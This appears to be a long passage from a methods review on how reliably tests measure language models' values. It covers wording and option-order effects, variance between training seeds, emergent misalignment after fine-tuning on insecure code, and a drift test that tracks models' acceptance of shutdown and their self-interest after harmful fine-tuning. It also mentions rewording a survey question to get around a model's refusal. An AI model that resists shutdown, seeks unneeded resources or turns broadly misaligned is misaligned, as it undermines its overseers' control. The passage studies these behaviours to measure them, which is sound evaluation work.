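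The 30 wordings also varied only the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the question, with versions such as "You are a typical person responding to the following survey question." These prompts ask the model to answer as a human, so the answers reflect how it plays that role as well as any values of its own. Nguyen and Ahmad did reword one question, to get around a refusal. Its median ratio was 1.45 when they asked about "the role of God" and 0.95 with the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?"

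An unstable model can also have a low ratio. Claude's answer on homosexuality differed from its answer under the first system prompt for 25 of the other 29 system prompts, but its ratio is low because the 12 models disagree widely on this question. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to the abortion question every time and has a ratio of zero. This shows that it is consistent, but not that its answer means what it would mean coming from a person.

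Despite all this noise, every model that answered enough questions to have a position on the map was in its self-expressive half, consistent with the broad finding of earlier studies. Exact positions were much less stable. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

### Changes of format and changes of phrasing

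Format changes that people would barely notice can shift a model's answers more than rephrasing the question does. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions with four options each. They varied only whether the options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of answers across 15 countries. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged three repetitions, so sampling noise can explain little of the shift.

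They also tested preferences indirectly, by having the models rate pairs of cover letters that differed only in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points shifted the average rating by at most 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before rating shifted it by up to 0.77. The request for reasoning changes how the model arrives at its answer as well as how the question looks, though an evaluator might regard both it and the number of points as minor choices of method.

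Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters answer personality questionnaires in the role of five different people. They used five equivalent versions each of the description of the person, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the options (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), and ran every combination. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than rephrasing the item or the description. On many items, the four kinds of change together explained more of the variation than switching to a different person. Larger models were less sensitive to these changes on average, but the problem remained at 14 billion parameters. An evaluator who writes five paraphrases of each question but keeps one instruction and one set of option symbols would therefore miss much of the prompt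 sensitivity.

The settings for generating answers seem to matter less than the prompt. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four open models with ten prompts and eight combinations of settings. Temperature and a limit on how many tokens the model could choose from at each step had no significant effect on any model's scores. The number of beams, the candidate answers that the software develops in parallel, affected Falcon3's economic and social scores and Llama 3's social score. The prompt significantly changed the economic score in all four models.

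This result supports the conclusion that temperature doesn't systematically push these models toward one political position, but it doesn't show that sampling noise is negligible. An analysis of variance tests whether the average score shifts with temperature, whereas sampling noise is the scatter around that average. Kamal and colleagues also tested each setting separately, which leaves the large differences between prompts in the error term and can make a small effect hard to detect.

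Kamal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and collected 2,693 test results. Fine-tuning shifted at least one score in every model, and non-political data did so about as often as political data. They trained once per dataset, after finding no significant difference among three training seeds on one of the datasets. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning on both scores depended on the prompt (a recipe-by-wording interaction).

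Questionnaires may also be more sensitive to wording than other tests of values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models the PVQ-40 questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in 3,000 situations from Reddit, in which each option expressed a different value. Five language models each rewrote the prompts for both tests. The effect of rewording, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. That is a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for an average questionnaire rating of 4, and 0.25 percentage points for a value that a model chooses in 10% of the decisions.

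Some of this gap comes from the design. Each questionnaire score is based on about four ratings, while the decision scores are based on thousands of choices, so a model could change many individual decisions and keep nearly the same totals. The questionnaire prompts also differed in content, not just phrasing. One asked about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", and another asked it to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state.

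Another drawback of the decision test is that all the models score alike on it. The profiles of any two models across the ten values correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the average human profile matched the models' equally well. This may be because the choices depend mostly on which action is sensible in the situation. Even a measure with little noise can fail to separate two models if the differences between them are smaller than that noise.

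The same issue complicates evidence about translation, an extreme form of rewording. Huang and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 in Chinese as well as English, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.95 or higher. But most pairs of different models correlated above 0.85, so a high correlation mainly shows that all models favor the same values. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) instead compared how five models ranked on the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis, although some of these reversals involved models with very similar scores. The general pattern held with independent translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of individual shifts changed.

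### Reversing the options after training

An interaction between training and wording can be large enough to reverse a result. Liu and colleagues, whose five survey formats an earlier section described, trained three base models on opinion questions. They set the share of answers that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and the remaining answers matched the majority view of an opposing group, such as Republicans. They then counted how many of a trained model's answers matched each group's majority, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and calculated an agreement score:

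$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

When the questions used the training format, the score rose with the share of Democratic answers in the training data. Asking for the model's own view, or adding that there is no right answer, gave similar curves. In the reversed format, the options appeared in the opposite order but were still labeled from 1 upward. In most cases, models trained on more Democratic answers then gave fewer of them.

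Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned preferences for certain option numbers. If the options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and Democrats tend to agree, a model can imitate Democrats by choosing low numbers. When the order is reversed, the same habit produces Republican answers. Results on an unrelated test support this explanation. On fill-in questions with two numbered options, where "1" was correct 51% of the time, the trained models chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time. On questions with lettered options, training barely changed how often they chose each letter.

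An invented example shows how this affects a comparison. Suppose that one recipe uses 90% Democratic answers and another uses 10%, and that the resulting models get these agreement scores:

| Training data | Usual order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Democratic | 85% | 30% | 57.5% |
| 10% Democratic | 15% | 70% | 42.5% |
| Difference | +70 points | −40 points | +15 points |

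The difference in each order is the sum of a part that comes from the content of the options, which keeps its sign when the order changes, and a part that comes from the option numbers, which changes sign. The content part is half the sum of the two differences, $(70 - 40)/2 = 15$ points, and the number part is half the gap between them, $(70 + 40)/2 = 55$ points. An evaluator who uses only the usual order measures 70 points and interprets all of it as opinion.

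More answers or more questions would not bring the +70 and the −40 closer together, because a recipe-by-template effect shrinks only as the evaluator adds templates. Here, showing each question in both orders is better than adding templates at random, because it cancels the number part exactly if the habit is equally strong in both orders.

The problem also occurs in models that weren't trained on survey answers. Liu and colleagues tested three standard instruction-tuned models in the same five formats. On average, a model's choice in the reversed format differed from its choice in another format on 47–51% of questions. For the other four formats, the averages were between 28% and 45%.

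Agreement between paraphrases gives little assurance that results will hold when the prompt changes in other ways, such as in the order of the answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of how far a model gives way to the user's opinion. For one version of OLMo-3 7B, the pattern of results across questions had a reliability of 0.92 between two phrasings of the opinion and −0.01 between two orders of the answers. Part of this difference came from the choice of scale, since reliability across orders was between 0.57 and 0.71 when the study measured the effect in log-odds.

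### Poor instruments or no stable values

These results may mean that models have consistent dispositions but the surveys measure them poorly, because option numbers, forced choices and instructions obscure them. Alternatively, many models may have no stable values on these questions, and the wording helps to produce their answers. Khan and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and describe models' answers as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", though they add that their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid.

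Their main example is an earlier finding that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison. The forced choice may have turned a negligible leaning into a ranking, much as greedy decoding always picks an option with a probability of 0.52. The neutral option may instead be a polite default that hides a real leaning, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

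Studies that changed the form of the answer or the content of the question support the first explanation. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that replacing the term named in a question changed a model's choice of label in 27% of cases, but changed its judgment in only 8% when it could answer in a free sentence. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three leading models on medical dilemmas. Paraphrasing the phrases that expressed the values changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the same text was repeated. Reversing what the patient wanted changed far more, so the models responded mainly to the content of those dilemmas.

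The explanation may also differ between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how strong the case for an action has to be before a model says yes to it. Under each of five rephrasings of the question, 15 or all 16 of the models stayed on the cautious side. On three reversed questions, in which "no" meant acting, seven models stayed on the same side all three times, but four switched all three times. This suggests that the apparent caution of those four was a preference for answering "no".

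Models' stated values only weakly predict their choices, but the link is also weak in people. Shen and colleagues found that models' survey answers only weakly predicted their ratings of concrete actions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between questionnaire and decision scores was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for the 47 human participants. When a scenario came up a second time with its options in a new order, the participants chose the same action only 69% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence that models have no values, because they would support nearly the same conclusion about people.

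Measuring several values with several instruments would give more decisive evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology: different measures of the same trait should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits (discriminant validity). If a model's apparent respect for authority is real, its score from a survey with balanced option orders should match its scores from free answers and from decisions, and these should match more closely than scores for two unrelated values measured with the same survey. Hung found that only about 12% of the differences between models would carry over to a new instrument. This counts against stable values, at least for preferences about outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss, but it doesn't separate option habits from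 responses to content.

Training can also help test whether a survey is sound. If developers shifted a model's opinions with essays or conversations that contained no numbered options, they would know which way its answers should move, and a sound survey should show that shift with the options in either order. The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't be used this way because the models learned the opinions and the option numbers together. Kaplan's drift test, which uses six paraphrases per question, comes closer, and a later section covers it.

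A developer can test, without any training, whether the result depends on who wrote the wordings. Two people independently write wordings for the same shutdown questions, including reversed ones, and each uses only their own set to compare the old model with its successor. If the two measured differences between the models agree to within their standard errors, the average over wordings has probably measured something about the models. If they keep disagreeing however many answers each person collects, the average describes one person's list of wordings, and the developer shouldn't report it as a change in the model's disposition.

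## Experiments that repeat the training

To measure how much chance affects a model's weights, researchers have to repeat the same training recipe several times and give every resulting model the same test. Each repetition takes as much compute as the first run, so most of these experiments use small models or short fine-tuning runs, and many stop at two or three repetitions. Their results can look contradictory. In one experiment, retraining a model changed its score about three times as much as sampling from it again. In another, two samples from one model disagreed about four fifths as much as models from different training runs.

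### What a training seed changes

Researchers usually repeat a training recipe by changing the seed and keeping the data, method, settings, number of steps and test the same. In pretraining, the seed can affect the initial weights, the order of the data and how the data are divided up. For *PolyPythias*, a set of 50 small pretrained models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used software that shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of equal length, so two runs with different seeds train on the same documents cut at different places.

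Repeated fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, so the spread among them leaves out any variation from pretraining. Researchers also don't always control every remaining source of randomness. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, seeded the order of the examples but not the random starting values of the weights that LoRA adds. Each run was still an independent draw from the training recipe, but its seed was not enough to reproduce it.

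Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, separated the sources of run variance in image generators. They scored each model with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and their models averaged 34.7. The training method adds fresh random noise at every step, so these models have a third source of chance besides initial weights and data order. Dufour and colleagues let one source vary at a time:

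| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID between runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing except rounding in the hardware | 0.047 |

The three sources together give a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.50 if their variances added. Their effects overlap, so holding one source constant removes less variance than its own row suggests. Varying only the data order usually gave nearly identical scores, with an occasional run that was much worse. Rounding alone produced models whose weights typically differed by 5–6% of their size, yet their scores varied less than those of repeated samples from a single model. The ranking of the sources may not carry over to most language models, because their training has no equivalent of the added noise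 unless it uses dropout or reinforcement learning.

### Repeated pretraining

*PolyPythias* contains ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These models are far smaller than any leading model, but few sets of repeated runs exist for larger models. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters in 2024 but, according to van der Wal and colleagues, had not released the checkpoints.

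Runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, in which the training loss (the error that training reduces) had suddenly spiked. Runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Between runs, kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that corresponds to two runs choosing the same option on about 62% of questions.

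Runs with the same average but different answers have a run-by-question effect, the term set to zero in the statistical model. This effect matters little for an average over thousands of questions, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a model will handle one particular request. Chang and colleagues found that identically trained models fail on different jailbreaks, which fits this pattern. More capable models would probably agree more often on tests of knowledge, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions. This reasoning doesn't apply to value questions, which have no correct answer.

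Models can also pick the same option while assigning it quite different probabilities. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$, and the divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly. In the explanation of greedy decoding, the two models that accept shutdown with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48 give opposite greedy answers, but their divergence is only 0.003. The pair with probabilities 0.95 and 0.55 has a divergence of 0.41, even though both models give the same greedy answer.

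The runs became more alike during the first 256 of 143,000 training steps, because all of them were learning little more than how common each word is. They became less alike between steps 256 and about 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. Their prediction error fell throughout, so models from one recipe can grow less alike while each of them improves. Larger models converged faster in the last phase, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

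The remaining differences varied by word. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were further apart after training than with their random initial weights. Training variance therefore seems to affect the words that carry an answer's content more than the words that connect them. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this on just 4,662 tokens of English text.

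Van der Wal and colleagues also scored all ten runs at each size for gender bias. One test measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence, and another how often it prefers a male word to a female one. Scores varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which are small and contain some poor items, rather than to real differences in bias. Under the statistical model, a short test could have this effect because the run-by-question effects don't average out over a few questions. Runs then get different scores on one list of questions and might rank in another order on the next. The experiment did not include a second list, which would show whether the runs really differ.

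### Repeated fine-tuning

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three training runs of the same recipe by researchers at a Greek AI company. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic.

| Measure | Training seed 42 | Training seed 43 | Training seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
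| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three models' average scores have a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. All three answered the same questions with greedy decoding, so neither the choice of questions nor a sampling seed can explain the spread, although greedy decoding may have enlarged small differences in probability. The researchers had previously compared recipes with one run each. After the third run, the range exceeded every difference they had measured between datasets and training methods, and they withdrew five conclusions.

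The weak run may have lost some reasoning ability, but much of its drop came from habits of answering, such as often leaving out the line that the scoring software reads. In another case, a new training seed cut the share of true statements that a model labeled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Answering "unknown" is closer to a disposition than to a skill, and researchers testing a model's values could easily mistake such a shift for a change in its opinions.

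The standard deviation between runs determines how many runs a comparison of two recipes needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each recipe needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma_R}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma_R = 4.4$ points, that is 11 runs per recipe for the largest difference the researchers had seen, 6.3 points, and 40 runs for a difference of 3.2 points. An 80% chance would take about 8 and 30. The researchers could afford neither. The estimates are themselves very uncertain, because three runs put the true $\sigma_R$ anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. At those two limits, the 6.3-point difference would need about 3 runs or about 400.

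A difference smaller than the range between runs can still be real if enough runs support it. Adding a second phase of training was associated with a 6.9-point difference in score across 15 separately trained models. Randomly shuffling the models' labels produced a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

All three runs reasoned in Greek, which the base model had never done. This effect of training was so large that one run would have been enough to detect it. But the share of reasoning in Greek was at its maximum, so it couldn't vary much between runs. The length of the reasoning has no such ceiling, so it is better evidence of stability. Typical lengths ranged from 132 to 152 words. The share of answers without the final line was not stable, ranging from 3% to 41%.

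### Values and dispositions across runs

Han measured how a change in a model's style affects social stereotyping. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B three times with the same recipe, using 519 examples, to give short Korean answers without headings or lists. Each model then answered 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. These questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The three trained models picked the stereotyped person more often than the base model did, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Nearly all of the increase came from choosing "unknown" less often.

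Stereotyping rose in all three runs, but the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. When Han resampled the templates behind the questions, only the first run's increase was distinguishable from zero. A researcher who had trained once could have reported a significant rise in stereotyping or no clear effect, depending on the training seed.

A control recipe used the same prompts but trained on the original long answers. Its three runs lowered stereotyping by 1.17, 1.30 and 1.28 points. The two recipes' results don't overlap, which is much better evidence for an effect of the recipe than any single run. But a test that treats runs as the units can't reach significance with six runs, because there are only 20 ways to split them into two groups of three, and even complete separation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Four runs of each recipe could have given a p-value as low as 0.03.

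Han trained models with two more recipes. One used the long answers cut to the length of the short ones, and the other used short answers that kept the hedges and clarifying questions. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model answered instead of choosing "unknown".

| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.12 |
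| Long answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.44 |
| Short, restyled answers | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.46 |
| Short answers with hedges | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 2.12 |

All 12 models share a base model, a set of prompts and a test, yet the standard deviation in the last row is more than 17 times the one in the first. If run effects were normally distributed and all four recipes had the same run variance, a gap this large between any two of them would appear at most 4% of the time. Run variance therefore seems to depend on the recipe as well as on the model and the test. An estimate taken from an earlier recipe could be far off, and the usual assumption that two recipes have equal run variance may be wrong.

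Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, repeated fine-tuning to study 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer toward that number. A bias score from −1 to 1 compares the model's answers with and without the element that should trigger the bias. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on its original instruction data and three times on the other model's.

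Bias scores varied slightly more between runs than scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Some biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. The comparison with MMLU is only weak evidence that biases are less stable than knowledge, because a bias score has twice the range of an accuracy score and is the difference between two noisy averages. The pattern across the 32 biases depended mainly on the pretrained model. On a measure of how well models fall into groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014.

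Two successors fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should therefore share much of their pattern of biases, which makes them easier to compare. The experiment can't show how a second pretraining run would change that pattern, because OLMo and T5 each come from a single run. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the grouping could come from either of those differences or from chance variation between pretraining runs.

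In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues described it in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model separately on insecure code and on secure code, with two training seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure-code model's score minus the insecure-code model's score.

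| Model | Effect, first training seed | Effect, second training seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant effect with both training seeds. Three more had one with a single seed, and the rest had none. Training each model once would have shown emergent misalignment in either two models or five, depending on the seed. All five effects were larger with the second seed. Perhaps each seed gave every model the same order of examples, in which case the differences between runs would not be independent across models. Even if they were independent, all five would go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

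Misalignment also appeared at different steps depending on the training seed. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because models usually learn to write insecure code before they become broadly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 24 of 40 in one run, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and at step 12 in the other, when it had learned 75%. Stopping the second run at step 24 would have produced a misaligned model.

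Reinforcement learning can change the sign of an effect. *Why2Speak* trains Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation and when it should stay silent. To test how much these decisions depend on the content of the model's written reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. In the base model, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting the reasoning off changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points measures how much the content matters.

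With a reward for correct decisions only, three runs gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02) when the researchers treated the test questions as the units of analysis. Three runs with an added reward for depending on the reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Training each recipe once would have given one of nine possible pairs. The effect of the added reward ranges from −0.047 to +0.180 across these pairs, and it is positive in six, zero in one and negative in two. *Why2Speak* therefore treats the training run as the unit of analysis when comparing rewards.

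These value-relevant results come from two or three runs per recipe, except for the gender-bias scores in *PolyPythias*. Kaplan's drift test, which the next section covers, also includes repeated fine-tunes.

### Subtracting sampling noise from the spread between runs

The scores of separately trained models differ partly because of sampling noise, so their spread overstates run variance. Dufour and colleagues separated the two most cleanly, because they varied both the training seed and the sampling seed. They trained one recipe 25 times and had each model generate ten sets of images, for 250 scores in all. Scores from the same model had a standard deviation of 0.137, while the 25 model averages had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. Sampling noise contributes a variance of $0.137^2/10$ to each average. Subtracting this from the variance of the averages lowers their standard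 deviation only to 0.436.

The ratio of 3.2 doesn't transfer to tests of language models' values. Each image-generator score uses 50,000 images, which averages away nearly all sampling noise, whereas a value test may use a few hundred answers. In the shutdown example, a score from 200 answers had a standard error of 2.3 points. If models from different runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio of run variation to sampling noise would be 0.4. With 20,000 answers from the same models, it would be 4.3. The largest source of run variance in the image generators was also the noise added during training, which has no equivalent in most language-model recipes.

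Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite balance in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, a study of difficulty labels. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five times by reinforcement learning on 1,023 math problems. They labeled a problem difficult if a model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, and then compared lists of difficult problems using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

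With 32 attempts per problem, lists of hard problems from different training runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.751. Two lists from the same checkpoint, which differed only in the sampled answers, had a similarity of 0.798. Resampling one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between training runs (0.202 of 0.249). The remaining 19% isn't exactly the share of variance due to training, because Jaccard similarities don't add up as variances do, but training had a much smaller effect than the comparison between runs alone suggested.

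Labeling problems by a cutoff magnifies sampling noise. A problem that a model solves exactly 10% of the time gets the "difficult" label in about 60% of tests with 32 attempts, so two tests of the same model disagree about it nearly half the time. Chakma and colleagues estimate that reaching a similarity of 0.80 takes about 40 attempts per problem, and reaching 0.90 takes about 242. An average over all 1,023 problems would be much more stable. The difficulty study is therefore more relevant to claims such as "this model refuses this request" than to claims about overall refusal rates.

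The subtraction of variances that an earlier section applied to three invented runs can also remove the sampling part from published results:

$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = s_{\text{runs}}^2 - \text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2$$

Here $s_{\text{runs}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores across runs, and $\text{SE}_{\text{test}}$ is the standard error of one run's score. The table applies this to the experiments that supply enough information. The standard errors for *Why2Speak* are approximate, derived from its p-values.

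| Experiment | Runs | Spread between runs | Noise in one run's score | Spread after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and colleagues, image quality | 25 | 0.438 | 0.043 | 0.436 |
| Han, stereotyping in points | 3 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| *Why2Speak*, reward for correct decisions | 3 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.089 |
| *Why2Speak*, added reward for depending on reasoning | 3 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

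Noise in the test explains almost none of the variation among the runs rewarded only for correct decisions. It could explain most of the variation among the runs with the added reward. However, the p-values also reflect differences between questions, and all the runs answered the same questions, so the subtraction may remove too much. Han's models answered at temperature 0, and testing one checkpoint again moved the stereotyping score by only 0.013 points. The test therefore repeats well, but temperature 0 hides the sampling variation that users would see. With only three runs, every entry in the last column is also very uncertain.

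An apparent difference between training runs can shrink with more evaluation data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule, rather than the training seed, to try to find a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They looked for the largest alignment gap between two runs where the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss. This gap shrank roughly as a power law in the number of evaluation samples. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the largest of many noisy differences is too large on average.

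Subtraction can't correct results that a researcher has turned into yes-or-no labels and combined across runs. Chakma and colleagues applied a published rule to 292 hard problems, discarding any that earned no reward in at least one of five runs, which left 74. Discarding only those that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. Using a single run left between 145 and 150. Under either rule, adding runs changes which problems are on the list but doesn't make it more accurate.

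Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent if the effect is significant with every training seed, and this definition has a similar weakness. If a single test detects a real effect 80% of the time, two runs will both be significant 64% of the time, and five runs will all be significant only 33% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the effects of 1.34 and 2.29 fall on different sides of the threshold, but their significance levels imply standard errors of roughly 0.7 or more for the first and 1 for the second. The gap between the effects is smaller than its own standard error, so the two runs may have had the same effect. Most of the 12 models showed no significant effect with either seed, so the finding that emergent misalignment is far from universal doesn't depend on this case. Averaging the effect over runs and reporting the spread avoids the problem, because each additional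 run then makes the estimate more precise.

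## A drift test checked against known amounts of harmful training

Most experiments that repeated the training measured skills or used only two or three runs, and few also varied the prompt wording. In October 2026, Kaplan combined repeated sampling, several wordings and repeated fine-tuning in one design, using questions about values. Kaplan also trained models on known amounts of harmful data, so that the size of a measured change could be compared with the amount of harmful data that caused it.

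### Questions, models and doses

The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions that check whether a model would accept being stopped or modified. The second has 30 questions on self-interest, which check whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Each question in these two sets has six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in one wording each. Every model answered every prompt twice at temperature 0.7, and a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, decided whether each answer was aligned.

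Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a pilot study of seven dispositions. In the pilot, harmful fine-tuning lowered the aligned rate across all seven by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered it on self-interest by about 18 points. When a topic is chosen for its large change, some of that change is probably due to chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study. The drop on these was 12 points.

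The main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase, was the second model tested. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the dose, meaning the share of questions with subtly harmful answers instead of correct ones. The doses for Qwen ran from 0% to 100%, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

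Drift is the aligned rate of a fine-tuned model minus that of a reference model, in percentage points. The reference is the model fine-tuned only on correct advice, rather than the original model, because harmless fine-tuning also changes behavior. After training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

### The null test and the sources of noise

The null test measures how far two scores differ when nothing has changed. Kaplan compared each model's first set of answers with its second. Both sets come from the same weights and prompts, so the expected difference is zero even if the judge is biased. Across 40 configurations of model and settings, the difference in self-interest scores averaged 0.6 points and was typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches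 the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

A null test checks only the steps that could differ between the two sets of answers. The earlier paper that developed the method, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), therefore added another kind of null test using speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. The true difference is still zero, but the answers pass through much more of the software, and this test exposed two bugs.

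The drift study's null test compares two sets of answers from the same training run, so it can't show whether the intervals allow for differences between runs. Comparing two models fine-tuned separately on the same correct advice would test this, but Kaplan trained only one.

To measure the judge's noise, Kaplan had it relabel 600 answers, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The table breaks down the variance of the difference between two models' answers to the same prompt. The design effect is the variance of the average drift, accounting for the similarity of answers to the same question, divided by what the variance would be if every answer were independent.

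| Self-interest, compared with the 0% dose | Judge | Models' randomness | Remainder | Design effect | Judge and randomness, share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | 16% | 84% | 0% | 0.9 | about all |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | 7% | 81% | 13% | 1.3 | 68% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% | 3% | 82% | 15% | 2.4 | 35% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% | 2% | 73% | 25% | 3.0 | 25% |
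| Llama, 75% | 2% | 96% | 1% | 1.7 | 58% |
| Llama, 100% | 2% | 84% | 14% | 2.7 | 32% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Sampling and judging errors are independent from one answer to the next, so averaging n answers divides their variance by n. Their share of the average's variance is therefore their share for a single answer divided by the design effect. For Qwen at the 100% dose with reasoning off, that is 75% divided by 3.0, or 25%. These shares are rough, and the published figures for Llama at 75% are not quite consistent, since a remainder of 1% is too small to produce a design effect of 1.7.

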